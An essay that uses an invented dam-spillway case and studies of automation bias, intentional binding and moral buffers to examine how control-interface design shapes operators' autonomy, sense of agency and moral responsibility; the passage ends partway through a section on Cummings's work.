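# Designers' responsibility for how control interfaces affect users' autonomy and moral agency

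## Control interfaces, agency and responsibility: the basic ideas

A control interface is the set of screens, inputs, alerts and defaults through which a person directs or supervises a machine. Pilots, nurses setting infusion pumps and office workers using software agents all act through one. The designer is whoever decides how the interface works, whether a single engineer or a whole company. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the rules for its operators. When a machine does harm, people argue over how the designer, deployer and operator should share the blame. A less obvious question is how far the designer's choices had already changed the operator's ability to act well.

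In an invented case, heavy rain is filling a reservoir at night. An operator in a distant control room can open the dam's spillway gates from a screen, and she must release water before morning to protect the dam. People are camping on a gravel bar in the river below.

Five design choices affect her that night. The first is how much of the work the software does. If she drags a slider for each gate, no water is released until she moves it. If a program reads the lake level and moves the gates unaided, she only watches, and may come to think of the release as something that simply happens at the dam. The second is what the display shows. One version shows the lake level, the gate position and a green light; another adds a camera on the gravel bar and an estimate of when the surge will arrive. She has the same control over the gates in both versions, but she can use it to protect the campers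 only if she has the camera. The third is which options the screen offers. If they are "open fully" and "cancel", she has to choose between protecting the dam and protecting the people on the river, when "sound the siren and wait twenty minutes" might have protected both.

The designer also decides what form her instructions take. She might set a gate to a given angle, or type "hold the lake at 142 metres" and leave the gate movements to the software. If a surge follows in the second case, she can say half truthfully that she never asked for one. Finally, the designer decides how often the system stops for her approval. She will probably pay attention to a single request just before the big release, but after forty requests in a night, mostly for movements of a few centimetres, she will probably approve the next one without much thought.

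### Autonomy and the sense of agency

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, defined autonomy as "the capability to act on the basis of one's own decisions", guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. (Engineers also call a robot autonomous when it works for long periods without a human, but that is a different property, and a machine can gain it while its user loses autonomy in the first sense.) Friedman and Nissenbaum's example was a colleague, "Jim", whose new video-conferencing set had no off switch for the camera or the microphone. Jim could not tell whether anyone was watching or listening, so he fixed an index card over the lens as a flap and sewed a felt bag for the microphone. The set was not broken, but it lacked a control that its user had good reason to want, as does a dam console with no siren button.

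Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote of actions "unduly" constrained, and the word "unduly" matters. An interlock that prevents the operator from opening every gate at once also constrains her, but few people would say it harms her autonomy.

Autonomy concerns what a person is able to do, while the sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, the psychologist James Moore (2016) follows earlier researchers in dividing this sense into two parts. The feeling of agency is the "background buzz of control" that accompanies voluntary movement when we aren't thinking about it. The judgement of agency is the answer a person gives on reflection to the question "did I do that?", and it draws on beliefs and circumstances as well as bodily signals. The two can differ. If something unexpected happens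 when you move, it may not feel like your doing, but if you are alone in the room you will conclude that it was. The dam operator would be in that position if a gate shifted just after she brushed the console.

The feeling and the judgement of agency are both unreliable guides to how much control a person has. Moore describes how the sociologist Henslin watched St. Louis cab drivers play craps in the 1960s and noticed that they threw the dice hard when they wanted high numbers and gently when they wanted low ones. Many pedestrian crossings have buttons that do nothing, because a timer runs the lights, and most people who press them never notice. On Moore's account, the brain builds the experience of agency from several cues, including its own predictions about a movement, the visible result and prior beliefs, and it relies most on whichever cue is most reliable. An interface supplies many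 of those cues, so a designer can change how much control people feel without changing how much they have.

Designers have long had a reason to give users a sense of control. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) quote a well-known rule of interface design that users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge". A designer can satisfy this rule by giving users actual control or only the sense of it.

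### Moral agency, responsibility and liability

Moral agency is the capacity to act on judgments of right and wrong and to answer for what one does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Western philosophers have mostly reserved it for human beings, who can choose freely between courses of action and deliberate about the consequences. Technology can restrict that capacity even when its purpose is good. An ignition lock that requires a breath test makes drunk driving hard, and critics object that conduct without a choice is not moral conduct. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek replies that laws and artefacts have always set conditions on what people can do without fully determining it. For example, some drivers used an air pump to get past early versions of the lock.

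A person is morally responsible for a particular act or outcome when they are an appropriate target of praise or blame for it. Causing the outcome is not enough. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect has caused it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he may well not be to blame.

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example similar to the dam case. John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must be aware of what he is doing (starting a treadmill rather than switching on a light), its moral significance, its possible consequences, and some permissible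 alternative. Philosophers dispute the details, and some drop the last requirement, but the dam operator has to get most of this awareness from her screen. Whether she knows that she is lowering a lake or flooding a campsite depends on the camera, and the alternatives she thinks she has depend on the menu.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would blame him for not knowing and so, indirectly, for the injury. Holly Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act". The dam operator commits one if she closes the camera window because it clutters her screen. But if her interface never had a camera window, someone else caused her ignorance, and to find the culpable lapse we have to look to the designer, or to a deployer who bought the cheaper version.

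Philosophers also disagree about whether the knowledge must be in the operator's mind when she acts. Suppose she learned in training two years ago that people camp on the bar. Some hold that she is directly to blame only if she is thinking of this as she opens the gates. Others hold that a dormant belief is often enough, since otherwise people could escape blame by taking care not to think. If an alert reminds her of the campers at the right moment, the dispute no longer matters in her case, which is a fair argument for the alert.

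Accountability is a relation between people in which others can require you to explain and justify your conduct. Legal liability is exposure to penalties or claims for compensation under the law. The two differed from each other, and from responsibility, after an accident at Cleveland Dam near Vancouver. The dam's spillway gate was operated remotely from a control room and routinely ran in an automated mode. On 1 October 2020 it dropped unexpectedly. The case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* gives the river's rise as 1.8 metres to 4 metres. The water swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and son. There was no public alarm. After another unexpected release in 2002, the owner, Metro Vancouver, had added alarms for its own staff but decided against a public warning system because of technical difficulties.

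In *Cleveland Dam Updates*, the dam's owner, Metro Vancouver, attributed the release mainly to human error in programming the gate's control system and said that it "takes responsibility for this mistake". It dismissed three employees, and in January 2023 it reported that police and the Crown prosecutor had confirmed there would be no charges against it or any individual. The phrase "human error" can mislead here because it suggests an operator pressing the wrong button, whereas a programming error is closer to the designer's work.

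### Levels of automation

Engineers use levels of automation to describe how a person and a machine divide work. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and has ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not perform. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it reports everything it did, at level 8 only what the person asks about, and at levels 9 and 10 only what its program's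 rules call for. At level 10 those rules also determine whether it acts at all.

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does not respond. Suppose the dam operator has gone to make coffee. If the system needs her approval for each action, the gates stay shut and the dam is at risk. If it acts unless she intervenes, the gates open and the campers are at risk. Which design is safer depends on which mistake is worse, and whoever picks the level has already made that judgment for her.

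The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) looked back over fifteen years of automation and found more and more supervisory jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The scale doesn't specify how long "plenty of time" is or whether the operator can see the river. One console at level 6 might give her ten minutes and a camera, while another gives her fifteen seconds and a green light.

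### Automation bias

A person with full power to refuse a machine's advice may still follow it. Automation bias is accepting a computer's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes one of its main definitions from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who in 1998 traced the bias to people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission the operator follows a wrong cue, as when she opens the gates on the program's recommendation although the camera shows tents. In an error of omission she fails to act because no cue came, as when the lake rises past its mark, no alert sounds, and she leaves the gates shut. In an earlier flight-simulator study by Mosier's group, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots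 to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who had it, 75% complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never consults contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which she sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They treat the weak form as akin to negligence. The strong form troubles them because such deference interferes with the operator's autonomous agency and with her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. They also exclude cases in which operators have no reasonable chance to check. That exclusion is useful because a diagnosis of automation bias puts the blame on the operator, which is convenient for everyone else. If she cannot check because the console gives her only fifteen seconds, the time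 limit is at fault.

### Real control and felt control

Whether the operator controls the gates and whether she experiences herself as controlling them are separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

She may have both. She sees the tents on the camera, sounds the siren and waits until the bar is empty. She then opens one gate by a quarter, and the river rises about as much as she expected. If she grows impatient and floods someone, blame is appropriate, and she will probably accept it.

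Or she may have neither. The program opens the gates at three in the morning and she reads about it in a log at six. She has no reason to feel answerable, and under the control condition she is not. But if the rota still lists her as the officer in charge, she must account for a release she had no say in.

A dead crossing button gives people a feeling of control without real control. Suppose an operator's console shows "Release now?" and the gates open a minute later whatever she answers. This is a pseudo-choice, one formally on offer that gives her no real power over the outcome, and it could leave her convinced that she drowned people whom she could not have saved. Such illusions are not hard to produce. Limerick and colleagues cite work by Sato and Yasuda, who induced in participants a false sense of agency over an external action that matched what they had predicted.

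Someone who makes a pseudo-choice may still be to blame. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise, provided they acted for their own reasons. If the operator sees the tents, does not care, and presses "yes", she seems blameworthy even though pressing "no" would have changed nothing. One could reply that she is to blame for pressing the button but not for the flood, which would have happened anyway.

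That leaves real control without the feeling of it. On Monday she typed "hold the lake at 142 metres", and Thursday's surge follows from that order, but by Thursday it looks to her like the program's doing. Or she has ten minutes in which a veto would work and lets them pass because the release does not seem to be her business. In a joystick experiment by Farrer and colleagues, described in the same review, participants attributed even their own movements to another agent once the cursor strayed more than 50 degrees from the path of their hand. Remoteness may add to the effect. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. This combination is bitter for the campers, because someone could have stopped the water but did not think to try.

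The four categories simplify the cases for clarity. Actual control comes in degrees, and it depends on time and information as much as on a working button. Felt control includes both the feeling of being in control and the judgement of whether one is, and these may conflict within the same minute. One operator could pass through several of these states in a single shift.

### The designer's share

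The effects of an interface can be hard to trace back to its designer. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. One of its operators testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety, and tended to ignore them. Bad interface design was one cause, along with software errors, inadequate testing and overconfidence, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. Designers can also fairly point out that people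 use tools in ways nobody foresaw.

Some of the usual arguments for shifting blame from designers to operators are weak. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If they are right, saying that the operator should have been more careful is a poor defence for the people who built the console. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that a computer system can weaken its users' sense of their own moral agency.

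The conditions of control and knowledge apply to designers too. They control whether the console has a camera, how many options it lists and how often it interrupts. What they could have known about how those choices affect an operator's conduct depends on the evidence, so experiments on interfaces also help determine which effects a competent designer can still claim not to have foreseen. How much responsibility does the designer bear when an operator misses the tents, or feels no part in a flood that she could have stopped?

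## How automation changes the sense of agency, and how that is measured

The dam operator who set the lake level on Monday could have stopped Thursday's surge, but did not feel involved in it. To test whether automated consoles commonly have this effect, experimenters need to measure how much agency a person feels. They mostly do this by asking people how much control they had or by asking them to judge a very short interval of time.

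### Rating scales and time estimates

Researchers can measure the judgement of agency by asking participants after each trial to rate, say from 1 to 7, how much control they felt over an object on the screen. Some measure it with a yes-or-no question instead, or have participants sort trials into those they controlled and those something else controlled. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that participants who notice the experimenter varying something tend to spread their answers along the scale, even if the experience was much the same each time. For instance, when experimenters delay the result of an action, ratings fall as the delay grows, although participants still perceive that they caused the result. Automation could easily bias ratings in the same way, since participants can hardly miss that the computer has started to do more of the work.

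The other measure uses a distortion in how people perceive time. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his colleagues found that people who press a button to produce a beep perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. When something else moves the finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, a mechanical arm or a piece of string, the gap tends to seem longer than it was. Haggard called the shortening intentional binding, and researchers treat it as an indirect sign of the feeling of agency. Its advantage is that participants answer a question about time, so they have little reason to shade their answers to suit themselves or the experimenter.

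Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, introduced interface designers to two ways of measuring binding. One uses the Libet clock, a small on-screen dial with a hand that goes round every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). The participant watches the clock and reports where the hand was when an event happened. In the baseline blocks of trials, she presses a button and nothing follows, or she hears a beep that she did not cause. These blocks measure her ordinary error in reading the clock. In other blocks, her press produces a beep after a fixed interval, and she reports the time of the press or of the beep. If she places the press 15 ms later than in the baseline blocks and the beep 65 ms earlier, her total binding is 80 ms. The method takes four blocks for each version of an interface, typically with forty trials in each, and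 it doesn't suit tasks that require looking at anything besides the clock.

In interval estimation, the participant does the task without the clock and then estimates how many milliseconds passed between her action and its result. Coyle and colleagues consider this method less robust, and it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the result has shifted. But it needs only one measurement per condition and leaves her eyes free for the task, so most experiments on automation use it.

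One measure of the sense of agency compares a person's errors in judging the time between a keypress and a tone when she presses the key and when a computer does. Suppose the tone follows after 700 ms. If she estimates 600 ms when she presses the key and 680 ms when the computer does, her errors are minus 100 ms and minus 20 ms. A researcher who sees that pattern over many trials will attribute the 80 ms difference to her stronger sense of having produced the tone herself. The comparison is necessary because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so one error alone is not evidence of agency. In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) had participants in virtual reality watch a button go down by itself and estimate the time until a tone. The real gaps averaged 467 ms and the estimates 308 ms, an error of nearly minus 160 ms, although the participants had not pressed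 the button.

The 80 ms shows that something about pressing the key changed the participant's perception of time, but the researcher assumes that this was her sense of agency. Most of the dispute over intentional binding is about that assumption.

### Four levels of autopilot

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) was the first study to apply both measures to a realistic automated system. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, each watched a simulated aircraft follow its planned route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the software ringed it in red. The participant or the software then performed each of three steps: choosing a new heading, dialling it in with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message reported whether the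 conflict was resolved.

At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, dialled it in and engaged it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading and displayed it, and the participant did the rest. At the third level, the computer also dialled it in, and the participant only pressed the button to engage it. At the highest level, the computer did everything while the participant watched, and a green light and a sound signalled when the heading was engaged.

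Participants completed nine trials at each level of automation, with the levels in random order. After every trial they estimated the delay between engagement and message, and after every nine trials they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they had caused the avoiding manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the estimated delays grew longer and the causal ratings fell, and all these differences were statistically significant. Within individual participants, the two measures were strongly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.84.

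At every level of automation where the participant still pressed the button, the press was the same and started the interval. Yet the interval seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also dialled it in. What participants had done before the press apparently affected how far they experienced the result as theirs. A dam operator whose console works out the gate setting and has her approve it is in the same position as a participant who only pressed the button. She has full power to refuse, but on this evidence she will probably feel that the release is less her own doing than if she had worked out the setting herself.

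The experiment supports only cautious conclusions. It had only thirteen participants, and each gave three time estimates for each combination of level and delay and one causal rating per level. The strong correlation comes from four points per person, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four points. At the highest level, participants timed the interval from a light instead of their own press, so the comparison with the lower levels combines the effect of losing control with the effect of timing a different event.

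The delays are also puzzling. Automation made a significant difference to the estimates at 1,500 and 2,250 ms but not at 750 ms, whereas Haggard's group had found that binding for a simple button press breaks down beyond about 650 ms. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window that depends on the task. They note that rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill more readily when the illness follows after a delay that fits their digestion than when it follows at once. That is plausible, but it means designers can't know in advance which delays to test, and a failure to find binding is easy to explain away.

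The participants' ratings also accurately reflected that they had less and less to do as automation increased. An interface becomes more troubling when the control people feel they have differs from the control they actually have.

### Steady decline or threshold

In the aircraft simulator, the computer took over whole stages of the task. Software often just improves a movement that the person is still making, as when a mouse pointer speeds up on its way to a button. Coyle and colleagues tested this kind of help by having participants move a pointer to a target and click on it while the computer gave them more or less assistance with aiming. A tone followed the click, and participants estimated the interval. According to Limerick and colleagues, participants noticed that the assistance varied and still showed binding when it was mild, but showed a significant loss of binding with medium and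 high assistance, even though the computer was doing exactly what they intended. Limerick and colleagues also describe a joystick experiment in which Kumar and Srinivasan found that binding weakened with automation when participants missed the target. This pattern disappeared when they hit it.

Success seems to count for a great deal when people judge their own control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested this in finer steps, with sixty participants across two experiments. Each participant used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer silently reduced the participant's error by a set proportion. At 90% automation, for example, a participant who was 200 pixels off centre saw the cursor only 20 pixels off. At full automation the cursor followed the target whatever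 the participant did with the joystick. In two further conditions the computer enlarged the errors. After each trial participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had had over the cursor and how well they had performed.

People using a joystick felt more in control when automation removed a third of the error than when they had no help. The rating had levelled off when two thirds was removed. At 80%, 85% and 90%, it did not differ significantly from the rating for unaided control. It fell below that only at 95% and at full automation, while ratings of performance stayed high. Earlier researchers had found something similar with a simpler task, in which participants reported more control when a computer prevented a dot from moving away from its goal than when every one of their key presses took effect. Inoue and colleagues obtained the same result after telling participants about the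 help.

Ueda and colleagues attribute the turning point to how people compare the result they expect from their own movements with the result they see. While the corrections are small, the mismatch is hard to detect, and people take credit for doing well. Once the cursor hardly ever errs, the mismatch becomes obvious. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary between machines. A tanker responds slowly and unpredictably, so its operator might still feel in control at automation levels above 90%, because she has no precise expectation to compare with what the ship does. The same would presumably hold for a dam operator.

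From these results, Ueda and colleagues conclude that allowing operators "a little contribution to control" may be enough to maintain their sense of agency while the machine delivers nearly all the performance. This is a fair finding about experience but risky advice for designers. A person who feels as much in control as someone working unaided, when the machine is shrinking her errors by 90%, overestimates her control and may find out only when the automation fails. Keeping people physically busy also does not guarantee that they will step in. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment with automated cars in which the system successfully reminded drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but they still failed to stop the car from hitting an object in its path.

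People also make the opposite error and feel less control than they have. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) used a gambling game in which players earn a little money each time a balloon on the screen is pumped, but lose that balloon's money if it bursts before they stop. In one experiment, with 43 students, the computer did all the pumping and the automation levels differed only in how the pumping began. At one level, students chose which key to press and when. At the others, the computer fixed the key, fixed both the key and the moment, or started pumping by itself.

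Students' average ratings of their control over the inflation fell with each increase in automation, from 5.12 out of 7 with no automation to 4.58, 4.10 and 3.77. The students alone still decided when to stop, and nothing else they did affected how much they won. They therefore reported less control over the whole process after losing a choice that made no difference to their winnings.

The players also behaved slightly differently, letting the balloon take about 21.7 pumps when the computer fixed only the key and 20.5 when it began by itself. In a separate experiment, 55 students took about 17 pumps per balloon by hand and 15 with automatic pumping. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation makes people more cautious by lowering their sense of agency. Automation did make the players more cautious, but the evidence that a lower sense of agency was the cause is weaker, because Chen and Zhang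 manipulated the automation and only measured the sense of agency. The players were also gambling with their own small winnings, which is very different from risking someone else's life.

How people experience automation also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. In Chen and Zhang's last experiment, a warning sometimes appeared before the balloon burst, and ratings of control rose as the warnings became more reliable. In 2023, however, Vantrepotte and colleagues had found that operators felt more agency over a less reliable system. Chen and Zhang suggest that the results differed because their own system missed dangers while Vantrepotte's raised false alarms. An operator can check and overrule a false alarm, but has no signal to respond to when the system misses a danger.

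Whether the sense of agency falls steadily or only past a threshold therefore seems to depend on what the computer takes over. When it takes over choosing, people report less control with each increase in automation, even if the choice is trivial. When it helps them carry out their own choice, their sense of control can hold steady or even rise until the help becomes very large. This pattern is only a reasonable working hypothesis, because the experiments also used different measures. Coyle and colleagues used interval estimates and found a loss at medium assistance, while Ueda and colleagues used ratings and found none until well past 90%. The same percentage can mean different amounts of help in different tasks, so designers can't assume that 90% is a safe limit.

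### Decisions with moral stakes

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment on moral decisions, which cursor-aiming tasks don't involve. Military cadets acted as drone operators over a battlefield. On each trial, a cadet decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only some trials posed a moral difficulty. The cadets decided without support in one block, with an AI system that leaned towards attack in another, and with a cautious AI system in another.

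The AI systems influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally hard cases. An implicit measure of agency was higher in those cases than in the easy ones, and cadets said they bore less responsibility with either AI system than without support. These results do not conflict, because the first compares hard cases with easy ones and the second compares AI support with none. A cadet deciding a hard case with an AI's advice was subject to both influences. She may have felt closely connected to the strike as she ordered it but, when asked, attributed part of the responsibility to the AI. Hard cases also demand more attention, so the rise in the implicit measure may not be a response to their moral weight.

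It is debatable whether the cadets were wrong to claim less responsibility. The AI only advised them and the decision to attack remained theirs, so by the usual condition of control they were no less responsible than when they decided alone. But the advice did change what they decided, so their claim was partly accurate. If so, the share of responsibility they gave up belongs to whoever set the system to lean towards attack. Designers of such systems should worry that the advice both moved people towards a particular decision and made them less inclined to take responsibility for it.

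Onlookers also shift responsibility towards the machine as its role grows. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because the process had given too little weight to mitigating facts. In the first story, the AI only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer made the recommendation. In the second, the AI drafted the recommendation and its reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the draft. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. On a seven-point scale, the average responsibility readers assigned to the reviewer fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 across the three stories, while the AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to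 4.76.

The participants made no decision and used no AI, so their ratings concern blame and do not directly measure anyone's sense of agency. Liu and Li themselves state a more serious limit. The stories spelled out how much authority the reviewer had, and the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together. Readers who then rated the reviewer's control were partly repeating what they had just read, so the strong statistical link between perceived control and blame shows little about how people arrive at either judgment.

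One comparison is still suggestive. The larger drop in blame was between the reviewer who did the analysis and the reviewer who could reject the AI's draft, although the second reviewer had full power over the result. Readers may have blamed her less because she was given someone else's draft, or because they thought she did less. Either way, an organisation that gives its reviewers AI drafts may find that outsiders blame them less, even though their authority to reject a result has not changed.

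### Does binding measure agency?

The experiments with aircraft and pointers depend on the assumption that a shorter perceived interval reflects a stronger sense of agency. Some psychologists think that this shortening, called binding, has nothing to do with intention, and that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. As Wiesing and Zimmermann recount, Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that unintentional mechanical causes also produce binding. Buehner and Humphreys had found in 2009 that an intentional action produces no binding if it does not cause the later event.

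In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to compare three conditions. Participants pressed a button themselves, watched a replay of a virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down on its own. They perceived the interval between the button's movement and the tone as equally short whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and as longer when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up experiment, participants reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched. Binding was therefore the same in two conditions that differed in reported agency. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from perceiving a cause through several senses at once, and that researchers must show an effect beyond this before relating binding to agency.

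Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected a statistical artefact. People who estimate many intervals tend to drift towards the average, and this might have hidden a real difference. They ran three experiments with 26 participants each. They first presented the intervals in blocks of equal length to reduce the drift, then in random order as Suzuki and colleagues had done, and finally in random order with recordings of each participant's own hand. The average estimates, in milliseconds, were these:

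| Order of intervals and source of the virtual hand | Participant pressed the button | Virtual hand pressed it | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, standard recordings | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Random order, standard recordings | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Random order, participant's own recordings | 378 | 410 | 411 |

In all three experiments, the interval seemed shortest to people who had pressed the button themselves, and watching a virtual hand did not shorten it. Wiesing and Zimmermann read this as support for the traditional view that intention drives binding. However, their explanation for the earlier result failed, because presenting the intervals in blocks did not measurably reduce the drift towards the average. They now tentatively suspect the hand-tracking equipment that Suzuki and colleagues used, which can lag and lose precision.

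Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) tested the role of intention more directly in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*. They compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were similarly predictable. Participants' estimates of the interval were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but both were shorter than estimates after external events.

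These findings are more compatible than the titles suggest. Wiesing and Zimmermann's participants either moved their hand on purpose or kept it still, so the advantage of the active condition could come from the intention or simply from the movement. Kong and colleagues separated the two and found that movement was enough. Haggard's original experiments do support a role for intention, because an involuntary movement lengthened the perceived interval. But a twitch caused by a magnetic pulse may be less predictable than a voluntary movement, and Kong and colleagues set out to equalise predictability. On the present evidence, binding is a real effect and people who act show more of it than people who only watch, but nobody has firmly shown that intention is the reason.

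Binding and ratings often disagree, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, list several studies in which the two showed no correlation. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite work by Siebertz and Jansen in which even two measures of binding, the clock method and interval estimation, did not correlate with each other. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants who shared a task with a computer showed no binding, even on trials in which they knew they had produced the tone themselves.

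The dispute weakens Berberian's experiment but does not overturn it. Movement cannot explain the differences among the automation levels at which every participant pressed the same button. A sceptic could argue that people who had chosen and dialled in a heading perceived a stronger causal link between the press and the message, or that they were busier and so judged time differently. If the first explanation is right, designers should still care about the effect, because automation made the outcome seem less closely connected to what participants had just done. The causal ratings, which do not depend on any theory of binding, also fell with each increase in automation.

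### What a designer can infer

A designer who collects ratings learns what users believe about their control, but other things also affect the ratings. Bergström and colleagues had people play a simple game by tapping their own skin, a button or a touchpad. Binding had been stronger for skin than for either device. In the game's questionnaires, people reported more control with skin than with the touchpad, but no more than with the button, which gave them the best results. The researchers suspect that other parts of the experience affect the answers. A high rating for a console may therefore mean only that it works well, and the joystick experiments showed that a machine can work well while doing nearly everything itself.

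Designers can use binding for the narrower purpose of comparing two versions of an interface. If the delays and movements are the same but users estimate the interval before the result as longer in one version, that version probably gives them a weaker sense of the connection between action and result. The size of a single user's error is not enough to show this. The method also does not suit most real work. Bergström and colleagues' clock measurements for the three input devices took about 80 minutes per participant, and interval estimation interrupts a task with constant questions about time. Berberian and colleagues hoped that binding might one day show whether an airline pilot feels in personal control, but the measure is still too noisy for that because it gives usable results only as an average over many trials.

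Neither measure shows how much control a person has. The designer has to test that on the console itself, by changing the operator's input to see whether the water changes and by timing how long the operator has to act. Felt control becomes informative when compared with those results. If operators feel in charge while their input makes almost no difference, the interface is misleading them, and the company that built it could hardly use their confidence as proof that they were responsible. The more dangerous fault is when operators can stop a release but feel that it has nothing to do with them, because the safeguard works only if someone thinks to use it.

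Designers who replace a gate slider with a computed setting and an approve button should expect, on current evidence, that operators will feel less control over what follows. It is much less certain how much worse the operators will then act. The cadets followed the AI's lead and claimed less responsibility, but the AI may have caused each effect separately. The students became more careful as their sense of control fell, which is the opposite of what one would fear at the dam.

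## Distance, reassuring displays and the computer as an authority

The worry at the dam is that an operator who sees only a lake level and a green light will open the gates on people she would have spared if she had been standing on the bank. Mary Cummings argues that interfaces can create this effect, which she calls a moral buffer. Her *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) dealt with weapons that fly by themselves and need a person only when their goal changes. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) extended the argument to medical devices and every other interface through which a person can harm someone.

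### How a moral buffer forms

Cummings's argument begins with missiles the US military had recently used in Iraq, which could hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Whoever launches one knows that people may die but sees and hears nothing of it, and Cummings thinks this probably weakens the operator's sense of accountability. People also tend to treat computers as if they were persons, especially when a system acts on its own and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots ask of their own flight computers, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" If the system's recommendations are also usually right, its users may come to treat it as a legitimate authority. Operators can then see themselves as merely carrying out a recommendation and hold the computer responsible for the result. Accountability erodes because nobody at the console feels bound to explain the decision. Thomas Sheridan,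 co-author of the ten levels of automation, had warned in 1983 that people might feel the machine was in complete control and disclaim accountability for its errors.

Cummings claims only that this can happen. In older weapon systems a commander decided to fire and a subordinate pushed the button. Cummings expected that highly trained officers would in future do both. They would redirect missiles within minutes and have full power to call off a strike. An officer who can refuse cannot say, as a subordinate perhaps can, that she was following orders, so she has more to gain from a buffer. She might also deliberate less than the planners of older missiles, who prepared for months and could not redirect a missile after launch.

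The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described moral disengagement, in which people suspend their self-censure in order to do something reprehensible. A pilot does this if he tells himself that everyone in the city below deserves to die. Cummings treats the moral buffer, a layer of ambiguity that a device or procedure puts between a person and her actions, as related but distinct. A buffer can make disengagement easier, but it can also affect someone who has no wish to excuse herself and doesn't notice that anything has changed. The difference matters for blame because disengagement is largely the operator's own doing, while someone else built the buffer. Cummings doesn't keep the two entirely separate. She calls the military phrase "distant punishment" a form of moral buffering, although it is a euphemism rather than a device, and Bandura counted euphemism as one way people disengage.

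### The cartoon dog and the intensive-care score

Cummings gives the example of a missile-strike planning program built on Microsoft Excel. Its likely user was a mid-career officer with authority to choose weapons and targets, and its help feature was a happy cartoon dog. She argues that such a cheerful picture could make users feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She considers the objection that a friendly screen might ease planners' great stress, but answers that making the task more fun is the wrong way to do that.

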